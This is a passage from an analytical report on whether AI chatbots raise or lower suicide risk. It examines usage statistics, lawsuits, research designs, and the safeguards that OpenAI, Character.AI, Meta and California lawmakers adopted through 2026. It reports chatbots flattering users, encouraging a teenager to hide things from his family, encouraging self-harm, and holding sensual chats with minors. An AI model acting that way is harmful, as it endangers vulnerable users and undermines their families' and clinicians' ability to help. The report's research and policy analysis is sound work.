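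The true number could be higher or lower. OpenAI says such conversations are so rare that a system that catches most of them will also flag some harmless ones, and it published no error rates. But the figure for users leaves out anyone who only hints at suicide. Sewell Setzer's last exchange with his Character.AI companion, which never mentioned suicide, would not have counted. OpenAI called the numbers an initial analysis and warned that later figures might not be comparable.

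OpenAI does not appear to have published newer percentages. In October 2026, its *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* put ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion but did not specify whether that was a weekly count. If it was, and the percentages had not changed, about 1.8 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 840,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The second assumption is doubtful, because both the models and their users have changed since the percentages were published.

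The alarming figure of a million people a week is roughly what one would expect for a product this popular, because suicidal thoughts are common. In a 2023 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one in five high school students had considered attempting suicide. Among hundreds of millions of users, many would mention such thoughts even if the chatbot had no effect on any of them.

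### Altman's 1,500 deaths a week

In September 2025 the broadcaster Tucker Carlson asked Sam Altman what kept him awake. Altman estimated that about 1,500 of the people who die by suicide each week had been using ChatGPT, since about 15,000 people a week die by suicide and about 10% of the world talks to it. He added that they had probably talked to it about suicide and that "we probably didn't save their lives" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025).

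The inputs are roughly right. Fortune (2025) cited the World Health Organization's figure of about 720,000 suicides a year, or about 13,800 a week, which would lower the result to about 1,400. Altman had already used the 10% share that April, when Fortune quoted him as saying about a tenth of the world used OpenAI's systems "a lot".

The calculation uses no conversations or medical records, and would give the same 1,500 for any product that a tenth of the world used. It also assumes that ChatGPT's users die by suicide at the world's average rate, although their ages, countries and health may differ from other people's. Altman was guessing when he said that these 1,500 people had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT. The estimate therefore can't show whether ChatGPT caused or prevented any death, and Altman did not claim that it could.

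People debating these harms often confuse three quantities: people in crisis who use a chatbot, deaths that follow such use, and deaths that would not have happened without it. OpenAI's 1.2 million is a rough count of people in crisis. Altman's 1,500 is a guess at the deaths that follow use. Nobody has a credible number for the deaths that chatbots caused or for those they prevented. The harm done by a looser default depends on the difference between the two.

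That difference could be large but hard to see. Suppose that 1,500 ChatGPT users do die by suicide each week. If using ChatGPT raises a person's risk by 5%, about 71 of them would have lived without it, or some 3,700 people a year. If it lowers the risk by 5%, about 79 more people a week would have died without it, or 4,100 a year. Altman's arithmetic gives 1,500 in both cases. These percentages are invented, but they show why a shocking transcript or a grateful user can't settle whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk overall.

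Measuring the effect of loosening ChatGPT's safeguards requires comparing the same chatbot under looser and stricter rules. Even a perfect estimate of ChatGPT's overall effect would not be enough. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide might send some people to a parent or doctor and leave others with nobody to talk to. A looser rule could therefore prevent some deaths and cause others, and its net effect is the difference between the two.

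### Counting the known cases

Known cases number in the dozens. The coordinated proceeding in San Francisco includes 33 suits, not all of them over deaths. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a 2026 review by Chung and colleagues of 36 media-reported cases in which people's mental health deteriorated after they used chatbots. Some of these people died by suicide, and the severe outcomes were disproportionately among adolescents. This pattern may partly reflect news coverage, because journalists are more likely to report a teenager's death than a middle-aged man's slow decline.

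Danish researchers avoided that problem by searching medical records. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they screened the files of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". PsyPost reports that the search, which allowed for misspellings, found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and agreed that chatbot use appeared to have harmed 38 of the patients. The most common problem was worsened delusions, with 11 cases. Other cases involved suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

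The 38 patients found among 54,000 (0.07%) do not give the rate of harm, because a case could be found only if a clinician learned about the chatbot and thought it worth writing down. The search therefore probably missed many cases. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the group, called the results the tip of the iceberg. He also thought that part of the rise in such notes over time came from greater awareness among staff. The notes can also make chatbots appear responsible for harm they did not cause, since a patient whose delusions are getting worse may bring a chatbot into them without the chatbot having made them worse. The researchers say the study does not establish cause. Some patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

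### Teenagers who turn to chatbots for support

Twelve percent of American teenagers have used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation, according to Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025, with a margin of error of about three points.

Two surveys led by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, cover a wider age range, from 12 to 21. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025) found that, as of February and March 2025, 13.1% had sought advice from AI when they felt sad, angry or nervous. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that the share was 19.2%, or about 8 million people, by November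 2025.

Regular use hardly changed, though. In the earlier survey, 65.5% of those who sought advice did so at least monthly, or 8.6% of all respondents. In November, 42.8% did, or 8.2% of all respondents. The increase seems to have come from people who asked only occasionally, although the wording of the questions also changed slightly. Feeling sad or nervous is also far from being suicidal, so these surveys don't measure how many young people consult a chatbot in a crisis.

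In November, 25.0% of users who asked chatbots for advice found it very helpful and 66.7% found it somewhat helpful. McBain and colleagues caution that users may be responding to flattery rather than to good advice. A survey also cannot reach anyone who has died, so a few users could have been seriously harmed even though most were satisfied. The results are still good evidence that a rule against chatbots discussing feelings at all would take away something that millions of young people value.

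Of the young people who sought such advice, 63.3% had told nobody about it, so parents and doctors would miss many cases of both harm and benefit.

The most direct evidence that chatbots may prevent suicides comes from a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty (3%) wrote that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that they volunteered this in answers to open questions, so a direct question might have produced more such reports. Zuromski and colleagues make the stronger claim that the app kept the same 3% from attempting suicide. Both versions rely on the students' own beliefs about what would have happened without the app. The families' lawsuits depend on a similar judgement by parents who have read the transcripts, so it would be inconsistent to dismiss one kind of testimony and accept the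 other without question.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm. That is higher than the share of teenagers who told Pew they had ever used a chatbot for emotional support, so the samples or the questions must have differed a lot. A figure this high needs confirmation from a second survey. It also depends on what the teenagers counted as encouragement.

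Very heavy use seems to be rare. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). Still, 2% of a very large group can be many teenagers. Adam's lawyers put his use at nearly four hours a day by March 2025, so the average teenager's experience is a poor guide to his.

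### Studies with a comparison group

Comparing chatbot users with non-users is difficult because people who feel worse are more likely to turn to a chatbot. In the November survey, 27.7% of those who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19.2% of all respondents. Nagata and colleagues describe a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. If chatbot users had a higher suicide rate than other people, their poorer mental health before they used chatbots could alone explain the difference.

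Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to allow for such differences. They found 3,451 people on the discussion site Reddit who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They did the same for people who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants, or about no AI. They then matched Replika users to people with similar earlier habits, vocabulary and signs of distress, and subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect everybody.

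Replika users began to use more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in their posts. They also expressed more grief and paid more attention to other people, which the researchers regard as partly positive. This is better evidence than a survey of users alone, but it does not establish that Replika made anyone's mental health worse. Someone might download a companion app because of a death or a breakup that week, and matching users on their earlier posts would not detect that. The rise in grief language fits this explanation. People who join a forum about companionship may also write more about being lonely. The study measured only the language of Reddit posts and did not track suicide attempts.

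Some researchers have assigned people at random to use a companion, at least for short periods, though Yuan and colleagues considered this neither practical nor ethical. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

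That result counts against the idea that companions generally make people lonelier, but it is weak evidence about suicide. In a group of 183, probably nobody would die by suicide within three weeks, whatever effect the chatbot had. People told to chat by a researcher may also form a weaker attachment than people who sought out a companion.

Longer use may have different effects. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot companion temporarily relieved loneliness, and other research linking intensive companionship use to lower well-being. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) questioned users twice and argues that sustained companionship lowers well-being by reducing the time people spend with others. But after accounting for earlier well-being, the direct link between intensity of chatbot use and later well-being was almost exactly zero. Any harm would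 therefore come through the loss of human contact, and without random assignment it is hard to be sure that the chatbot caused that loss.

### What could measure the effect

Zuromski and colleagues, who work at the counselling service Crisis Text Line, propose following teenagers already at high risk, such as patients leaving a psychiatric ward. Participants would answer short questions several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and who they had turned to. With consent, researchers would link the answers to the participants' chatbot transcripts to see whether suicidal thoughts tend to rise before or after a conversation, and which kinds of chatbot reply come before an improvement. A teenager's mood might still change for reasons that don't appear in the answers or transcripts.

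Staggering a policy change would come closer to measuring the harm caused by a looser default. A company that planned to tighten its rules on suicide could introduce them to randomly chosen groups of users over several months, then compare outcomes between users who already had the new rules and those still waiting. Because chance would decide who waited, a difference in outcomes could be attributed to the rules. Loosening safeguards for suicidal users as an experiment would be indefensible, but a company that cannot give everyone a new safeguard on the same day has to choose some order anyway.

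The main obstacle is the size of the study needed. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. By a standard calculation, a study would need to follow about 5 million users in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% change in that rate, and about 73 million in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 5% change. ChatGPT has enough users for either study, but OpenAI would have to link accounts to death records. Few countries make that easy, and many users would resent it.

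Suicide attempts are more common than deaths, so a study of attempts could be far smaller. Among high-risk people, 10% of whom would otherwise attempt suicide during the study, about 3,800 in each group would be enough to detect a 20% change in that rate. Hospital records could identify attempts that led to treatment. The Danish team has shown that such records can be searched, but it relied on doctors' notes to learn who used a chatbot. A proper study would need the account data.

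Companies would also have to change one safeguard at a time to show which ones work. In its October 2025 announcement, OpenAI described a retrained model, wider access to crisis lines, the rerouting of sensitive conversations and reminders to take breaks, so a fall in suicide attempts that autumn would not have shown which change had worked. Outsiders without the company's records can only look for an effect in national statistics. If a tenth of a population used ChatGPT and a new rule changed their risk by 5%, the national suicide rate would move by half a percent, which would be very hard to distinguish from normal yearly variation.

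## What safeguards did companies and lawmakers add?

Companies changed their products before there was evidence of how many deaths the changes might prevent. Between September 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI began switching distressed users to a more careful model, gave parents some control, set up alerts about suicidal teenagers, began estimating users' ages and wrote stricter rules for minors. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s, and Meta withdrew its AI characters from teenagers. California passed a law that mainly requires disclosure, crisis referrals and reporting.

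Few of these safeguards brought back the flat refusals of OpenAI's 2022 guidelines. OpenAI still wanted ChatGPT to keep talking to adults in distress, and tried to make those conversations safer. The refusals that did return mostly applied to minors.

### Passing distressed users to another model

OpenAI published a list of planned improvements on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued. On 2 September it announced a 120-day push to launch as many of them as possible. One of the first was routing sensitive conversations to a different model.

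ChatGPT already had a router, software that chooses between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model based on the conversation. OpenAI planned to have it also send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI trains these models to reason about its written safety rules before they reply, and in its tests they followed the rules more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

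By late September OpenAI was testing the system with users. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router chooses a model for each message and that any switch is temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Routing changes which model answers without changing any model's refusal threshold. It could have helped Adam Raine, since GPT-4o did much worse than a reasoning model on OpenAI's harder self-harm test. But the router can act only on distress that the software detects. OpenAI's classifier gave Adam's last photograph a score of zero for self-harm, and Sewell Setzer's last messages about coming home contained no obvious warning sign.

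OpenAI later removed the router for people on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription, which also ended the routing of distressed users on those plans, according to The Decoder. OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model that now answered everyone on those plans, did as well as its reasoning models or better on most safety tests. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, from ChatGPT.

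### Parental controls

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025, 34 days after the Raines sued. Either a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link their accounts, and the person invited has to accept (OpenAI, *Introducing parental controls*, 2025).

Linking a parent's account to a teenager's turns on a filter that reduces the teenager's exposure to graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. Only the parent can turn the filter off. The parent can also set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, disable voice conversations, memory or image generation, and stop OpenAI from using the teenager's chats for training.

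Most of these settings do nothing until a parent changes them. According to *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page that OpenAI updates, quiet hours are off by default, while voice, image generation, the use of chats for training and, except in some regions, memory are on. A parent who links the accounts and changes nothing gets the filter and the safety alerts, but ChatGPT still remembers earlier conversations. Lawyers for the Raines regard memory as one of the ways ChatGPT held their son's attention.

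The controls also have gaps that OpenAI states openly:

- Linking is optional, and each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian.
- Either of them can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does so, the parent gets a notice, but can no longer manage the settings or receive alerts.
- Parents cannot read the conversations or see when their child is using ChatGPT, and OpenAI's support staff will not give them a transcript.

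Parents cannot read their teenagers' conversations, for good reason. A teenager who expects a parent to read everything may stop confiding in the chatbot without starting to confide in anyone else, and some teenagers' troubles involve their parents. Optional account linking is harder to defend as a protection for those most at risk. It suits families who already talk about ChatGPT, but RAND's November 2025 survey found that most young people who ask a chatbot for advice about their feelings tell nobody they do so.

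### From a flag to a parent's phone

The alerts address a more specific failure. As far as anyone has shown, the hundreds of flags on Adam's messages never reached a person. Under the system launched in September 2025, software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of trained reviewers examines the cases it flags. If they find signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the linked parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out.

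The alert describes the kind of concern and suggests sources of help, but does not quote the conversation. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false alarms and judged that better than staying silent. It also warns parents that the system does not provide real-time monitoring and may need a few hours after accounts are linked before it can send alerts.

These alerts reversed part of OpenAI's policy on privacy. On 26 August the company had said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because ChatGPT conversations are so private. Three weeks later, Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom. He wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent.

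OpenAI's other statements were less definite about that last step. Its *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published the same day, said only that the company "may involve law enforcement" in a rare emergency. When the alerts launched two weeks later, OpenAI was still working out when and how to contact emergency services. Its current help page on parental controls tells parents to call those services themselves if someone is in immediate danger, and doesn't describe OpenAI doing so. The process for alerting parents is well documented, but it is unclear how often, if ever, OpenAI contacts the authorities.

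OpenAI has since widened the alerts. According to a 13 July 2026 update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of its launch announcement, OpenAI also alerts parents if it bans their child's account for violent activity. The company does not intend these alerts to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. It added alerts about eating disorders in August 2026.

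The parental settings and the alerts are controls outside the model, and they treat minors differently from adults. Neither makes ChatGPT refuse requests it had stopped refusing. The alerts are probably more important, because they can bring in another person even when ChatGPT has given a bad answer.

### Retraining the model with clinicians

In October 2025 OpenAI changed how GPT-5 answers in conversations involving psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. It wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in these areas. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal answers, rating the safety of real ones or advising on the approach. OpenAI used this material to train the model further and described the results on 27 October.

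OpenAI also amended the Model Spec to have ChatGPT respect users' relationships with other people, avoid confirming unfounded beliefs that might be linked to distress, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. The last change matters most for exchanges like Sewell's final one. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for new models. Until then, a model could have encouraged dependence without failing any of those tests, much as the flattering GPT-4o update had passed its checks in April.

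The retraining applied to both adults and minors, and it did not make ChatGPT go back to refusing sensitive conversations. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. In the recommended reply, ChatGPT says that no aircraft can do this, offers calming exercises, suggests talking to a friend or a professional, and gives a crisis line number. It then says "Let's keep talking" and asks what frightens the user most. In another example, a user prefers ChatGPT to real people. ChatGPT replies that it cannot replace people and asks what makes talking to it easier.

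Both replies contradict the user or point to other people, avoiding the flattery typical of GPT-4o. But both also end with a question that invites another message. The Raines' lawyers blame the instruction to stay in such conversations for drawing Adam in, and OpenAI did not abandon that approach. It implicitly assumes that a long conversation with a better-trained model does less harm than a short one that leaves the person alone.

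### Estimating who is under 18

To apply stricter rules to teenagers, OpenAI has to know which users are teenagers. At first it relied mainly on the age users gave when they signed up. By 18 December 2025, less than four months after the Raines sued, it was in the early stages of rolling out a system to predict users' ages. It described the system in more detail on 20 January 2026.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the times of day it is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. The estimate can also draw on the topics a user discusses, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the teenage version. This means fewer teenagers will get the adult version, but more adults will lose access to some content by mistake.

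An adult placed in the teenage version can prove their age to Persona, an identity-checking company, with a live selfie or an official document, depending on the country. In Italy, Persona may require both. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the image, which Persona deletes within seven days. Adults who don't want to verify their age can keep using the restricted version. Because its age estimates can change, OpenAI may move an account into the teenage version long after its owner started using it as an adult. It stops estimating once the user has verified their age.

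If a teenager unlinks their account from a parent's, age prediction keeps the teenage protections in place as long as OpenAI still recognises the user as a minor. The parent stops receiving alerts, however, because those go only to linked parents.

### Different rules for teenagers

The rules for minors were the clearest return to refusal. In September 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT should help adults who want to write a story that depicts a suicide, but that OpenAI would train it not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even in creative writing. For teenagers, this would bring back something close to OpenAI's 2022 ban on content that "depicts" self-harm.

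A model that followed such a rule would have declined to answer Adam even after he wrote that he was building a character. The rule somewhat restricts teenagers who really do write fiction, but it means the model doesn't have to judge whether the fiction is genuine.

On 18 December 2025, OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to the Model Spec for users aged 13 to 17. ChatGPT must put these users' safety ahead of other goals, encourage offline relationships, and neither talk down to teenagers nor treat them as adults. It must take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, romantic roleplay, dangerous activities and body image, and when a teenager asks it to keep unsafe behaviour secret. According to the Raines, ChatGPT had itself encouraged secrecy by asking Adam not to leave something where his family might find it.

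The principles came out a week after 42 state attorneys general urged large technology companies to do more to protect children and vulnerable users, CDO Magazine reported. As with earlier editions of the Model Spec, the model's behaviour may not yet match the text.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI combined these measures in ChatGPT for Teens, the version that users now get if they give an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (OpenAI, 2026) describes added reminders to take breaks, warnings before a teenager uploads a sensitive picture, and tools that steer homework questions towards step-by-step help. Tighter rules on companionship also bar ChatGPT from using romantic language with a teenager, encouraging emotional dependence, or implying that it has feelings or consciousness.

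The 2026 rules, at least on paper, address chatbots that become a teenager's closest confidant through hundreds of individually harmless messages. The 2022 passage on inappropriate content, whose loss the Raines' lawyers regret, only listed things the assistant should not write about, so the 2026 rules are stricter in this respect.

### An alert that adults can choose

Parental controls cannot help many of the people in the lawsuits against OpenAI, because they are adults. In August 2025 the company said it was considering letting users name someone for ChatGPT to contact in a severe crisis. It launched this feature, called Trusted Contact, on 7 May 2026.

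A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then examine the case. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives a target of less than an hour for this review. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and asking them to check in. Like the alerts to parents, the message includes no part of the conversation.

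The user can remove the contact at any time, and the contact can also withdraw. This respects an adult's right to decide who knows about their mental health, but the feature can only help people who set it up before a crisis. Someone who feels they have nobody to name gets no benefit from it. An hour may be too long for a person in immediate danger.

OpenAI's measures cover part of what the Raines asked the court to order. OpenAI estimates users' ages, though the Raines wanted compulsory age checks. It also alerts parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, as they requested, but only if the accounts are linked and a reviewer agrees that the danger is serious. The Raines also wanted ChatGPT to end conversations about suicide methods automatically and an independent monitor to audit it every quarter, but OpenAI's measures include neither.

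### Character.AI closes its chats to minors

Character.AI went much further than OpenAI but took longer. On the day Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024, the company introduced changes meant to stop sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reports that the company would also show a link to a suicide helpline when a conversation turned to self-harm, and send every user a reminder after an hour of chatting. Parents would later be able to see how long their children spent on the platform and which characters they talked to most.

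A year later, on 29 October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit. It also introduced a system for checking ages, Fortune (2025) reported.

In its explanation, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company cited questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This is a significant admission because open-ended chat was the company's product. If a teenager can be harmed by becoming attached to a character that never says anything forbidden, a better filter will not solve the problem. Sewell's last exchange fits that concern better than it fits any rule about forbidden words.

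Character.ai's phase-out of open chat for under-18s affected about a tenth of the app's 20 million users. It started in the United States on 24 November and then spread to other countries. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* explains that teenagers could instead use a feature called Stories, in which they choose how a plot develops. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists 25 November as the date from which under-18s could no longer chat openly with the characters.

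Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors but kept it for adults. At least in Garcia's account, the company had never had a strict refusal rule to restore.

Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in October, in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, that the company had since gone bankrupt. Forty attorneys general have intervened over who may buy its users' conversations. They cite 2.1 million American accounts whose owners had declared an age under 18, and they want any buyer to respect users' decisions to opt out (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). The ban on teenagers' chats did not settle what would happen to the messages they had already written. The ban was also the company's own policy, and California's chatbot law would not oblige a new owner to keep it.

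### Meta rewrites its rules for minors

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document that set rules for the company's chatbots. The rules let chatbots hold romantic or sensual conversations with children, according to the Reuters report carried by Dawn (*Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, 2025). Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those parts after Reuters asked about them (Computing, *Meta's AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*).

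About two weeks later, Meta announced what it called interim changes. Its chatbots would no longer talk with teenagers about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or romance, and would point them to professional help. Teenagers also lost access to user-made characters such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". The Decoder (2025) reported that a Meta spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, admitted the earlier rules had been inadequate. Refusing to discuss these topics with minors is much blunter than OpenAI's retraining, which teaches ChatGPT to keep talking about suicide with care.

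In October, Meta promised in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) that parents would be able to switch off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see which topics their children discussed with the characters and with Meta's general assistant. Parents could already limit a teenager's total time in the app to as little as 15 minutes a day. Parents would learn more from seeing the topics than they do from OpenAI, which alerts a parent with a linked ChatGPT account only if a reviewer sees a serious danger.

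Meta also said its chatbots should give teenagers only answers that would be suitable in a film for viewers aged 13 and over. In April 2026, after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, the industry body behind American film ratings, Meta added a note that the association had not rated or endorsed Meta's settings.

On 23 January 2026, before the promised controls over AI characters arrived, Meta announced that teenagers everywhere would lose access to the characters within weeks while it built a new version. The pause covers users who gave a teenager's date of birth and those Meta's software flags as likely teenagers. They can still use the general assistant. Meta called the pause temporary but gave no end date.

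Within three months of each other, Meta and Character.AI both stopped offering minors chatbots that play a character, after first trying to restrict what the characters could say. Teenagers can still use ChatGPT and Meta's assistant, on the assumption that a general assistant is less likely to become a substitute for a friend. That assumption is open to doubt, because Adam's conversations began with homework.

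### The federal inquiry and California's law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor the chatbots' effects on children, enforce age limits, and make money from users' engagement. At the time, the public knew about the companies' testing mainly from lawsuits and the companies' own announcements. The FTC acted under section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The orders did not require the companies to add any safeguards.

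California set legal duties through Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law's text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), applies to AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, as well as some video game characters and voice-controlled speakers.

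The law firm ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025) points out that this definition depends on what a system can do. A company cannot avoid the law just by calling its product an assistant. ChatGPT arguably meets the definition because it remembers users and can talk to them as a friend would, although no court is known to have ruled on this.

For users of any age, the company must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. The company may not let users talk to the chatbot unless the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish details of it. The company must also warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

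If the company knows that a user is a minor, it has three further duties. It must tell the user that they are talking to an AI. During continuing conversations, it must by default remind the user at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

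From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year and which protocols they use to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish data from the reports. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal costs and the larger of their actual damages and $1,000 per violation.

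These duties would probably not have changed much in Adam's case. ChatGPT already referred him to crisis services, and his family's complaint is largely about what it wrote before and after those referrals. The protocol the law requires for preventing harmful content could address that, but the company decides how to design it. Few teenagers would see the three-hour reminder, since sessions that long are rare by OpenAI's count. The law does not require companies to check ages, alert parents or end dangerous conversations.

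The right to sue may have more effect than the individual duties. A family could sue over a specific legal obligation as well as under general rules about defective products and negligence, because the law's remedies add to existing ones. The family would still have to show that the violation caused an injury.

The annual reports will be useful because they will give the public regular figures whether or not companies want to publish them, but the figures will be easy to misread. A rise in referrals could mean that more users are in distress, that the software has become better at detecting distress, or that it has started to refer people who do not need help. The law does not require companies to report what happened after a referral.

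The reach of SB 243 also depends on what counts as knowing that a user is a minor, and the law does not say whether an estimate from an age prediction system is enough. ZwillGen expects many companies to rely on another recent California law, which requires app stores to pass on information about users' ages. A bill to expand SB 243, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would tie the duties to "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor. It would also require companies to prevent sexual material, while the present law requires reasonable measures to prevent it.

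### Other states and Congress

New York enacted a law on AI companions before California did. The New York law took effect on 5 November 2025 and requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's was the first such law with protections specifically for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

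Many other states have followed with proposals. Legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to Ambrose (2026) in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Most bills in American legislatures never become law, so the count is a better measure of political interest than of protection. Ambrose warns that states may create conflicting rules, and favours transparency, parental controls and narrow safeguards over age verification and outright bans.

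Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill on 28 October 2025 that would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. Character.AI announced its own ban the next day. The company said it had acted after news reports and questions from regulators, and the prospect of a federal ban probably added to the pressure.

At the end of November 2026, companies' duties towards young chatbot users still came mainly from state law and their own promises. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called on lawmakers to replace voluntary commitments with a legal duty of care. This would require chatbot companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, including dangers that a list of specific requirements leaves out. It would also leave more for courts to decide afterwards, including what counts as reasonable.

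### How long the measures took

A measure that followed an event was not necessarily caused by it. OpenAI said it had begun work on features for families earlier in 2025, so the 34 days between the Raines' lawsuit and the parental controls understate how long the controls took to build. This timeline also suggests that the lawsuit affected the timing of the controls more than the idea for them. The slower measures tended to need something that did not exist yet, such as a way to recognise teenagers who had not given their real age.

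| Preceding event | Measure | Delay | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | Character.AI restricts sexual conversations with minors, October 2024 | Same day | Treated minors differently |
| Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | California's SB 243, signed 13 October 2025 | About 12 months | Required controls around the model, with extra duties for minors |
| Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s, 25 November 2025 | About 13 months | Took a product away from minors |
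| Reuters' report on Meta, 14 August 2025 | Meta's interim rules, late August 2025 | About two weeks | Added refusals for minors |
| Reuters' report on Meta, 14 August 2025 | FTC inquiry, 11 September 2025 | 28 days | Required information, no safeguard |
| Reuters' report on Meta, 14 August 2025 | Meta announces a pause of AI characters for teenagers, 23 January 2026 | 162 days | Took a product away from minors |
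| The Raines' lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI tests routing of sensitive conversations, by 28 September 2025 | 33 days or less | Added a control around the model |
| The Raines' lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI's parental controls and alerts, 29 September 2025 | 34 days | Added controls around the model, for minors |
| The Raines' lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI announces retraining with clinicians, 27 October 2025 | 62 days | Changed how the model answers everyone, without restoring refusal |
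| The Raines' lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI's Under-18 Principles, 18 December 2025 | 114 days | Set stricter rules for minors |
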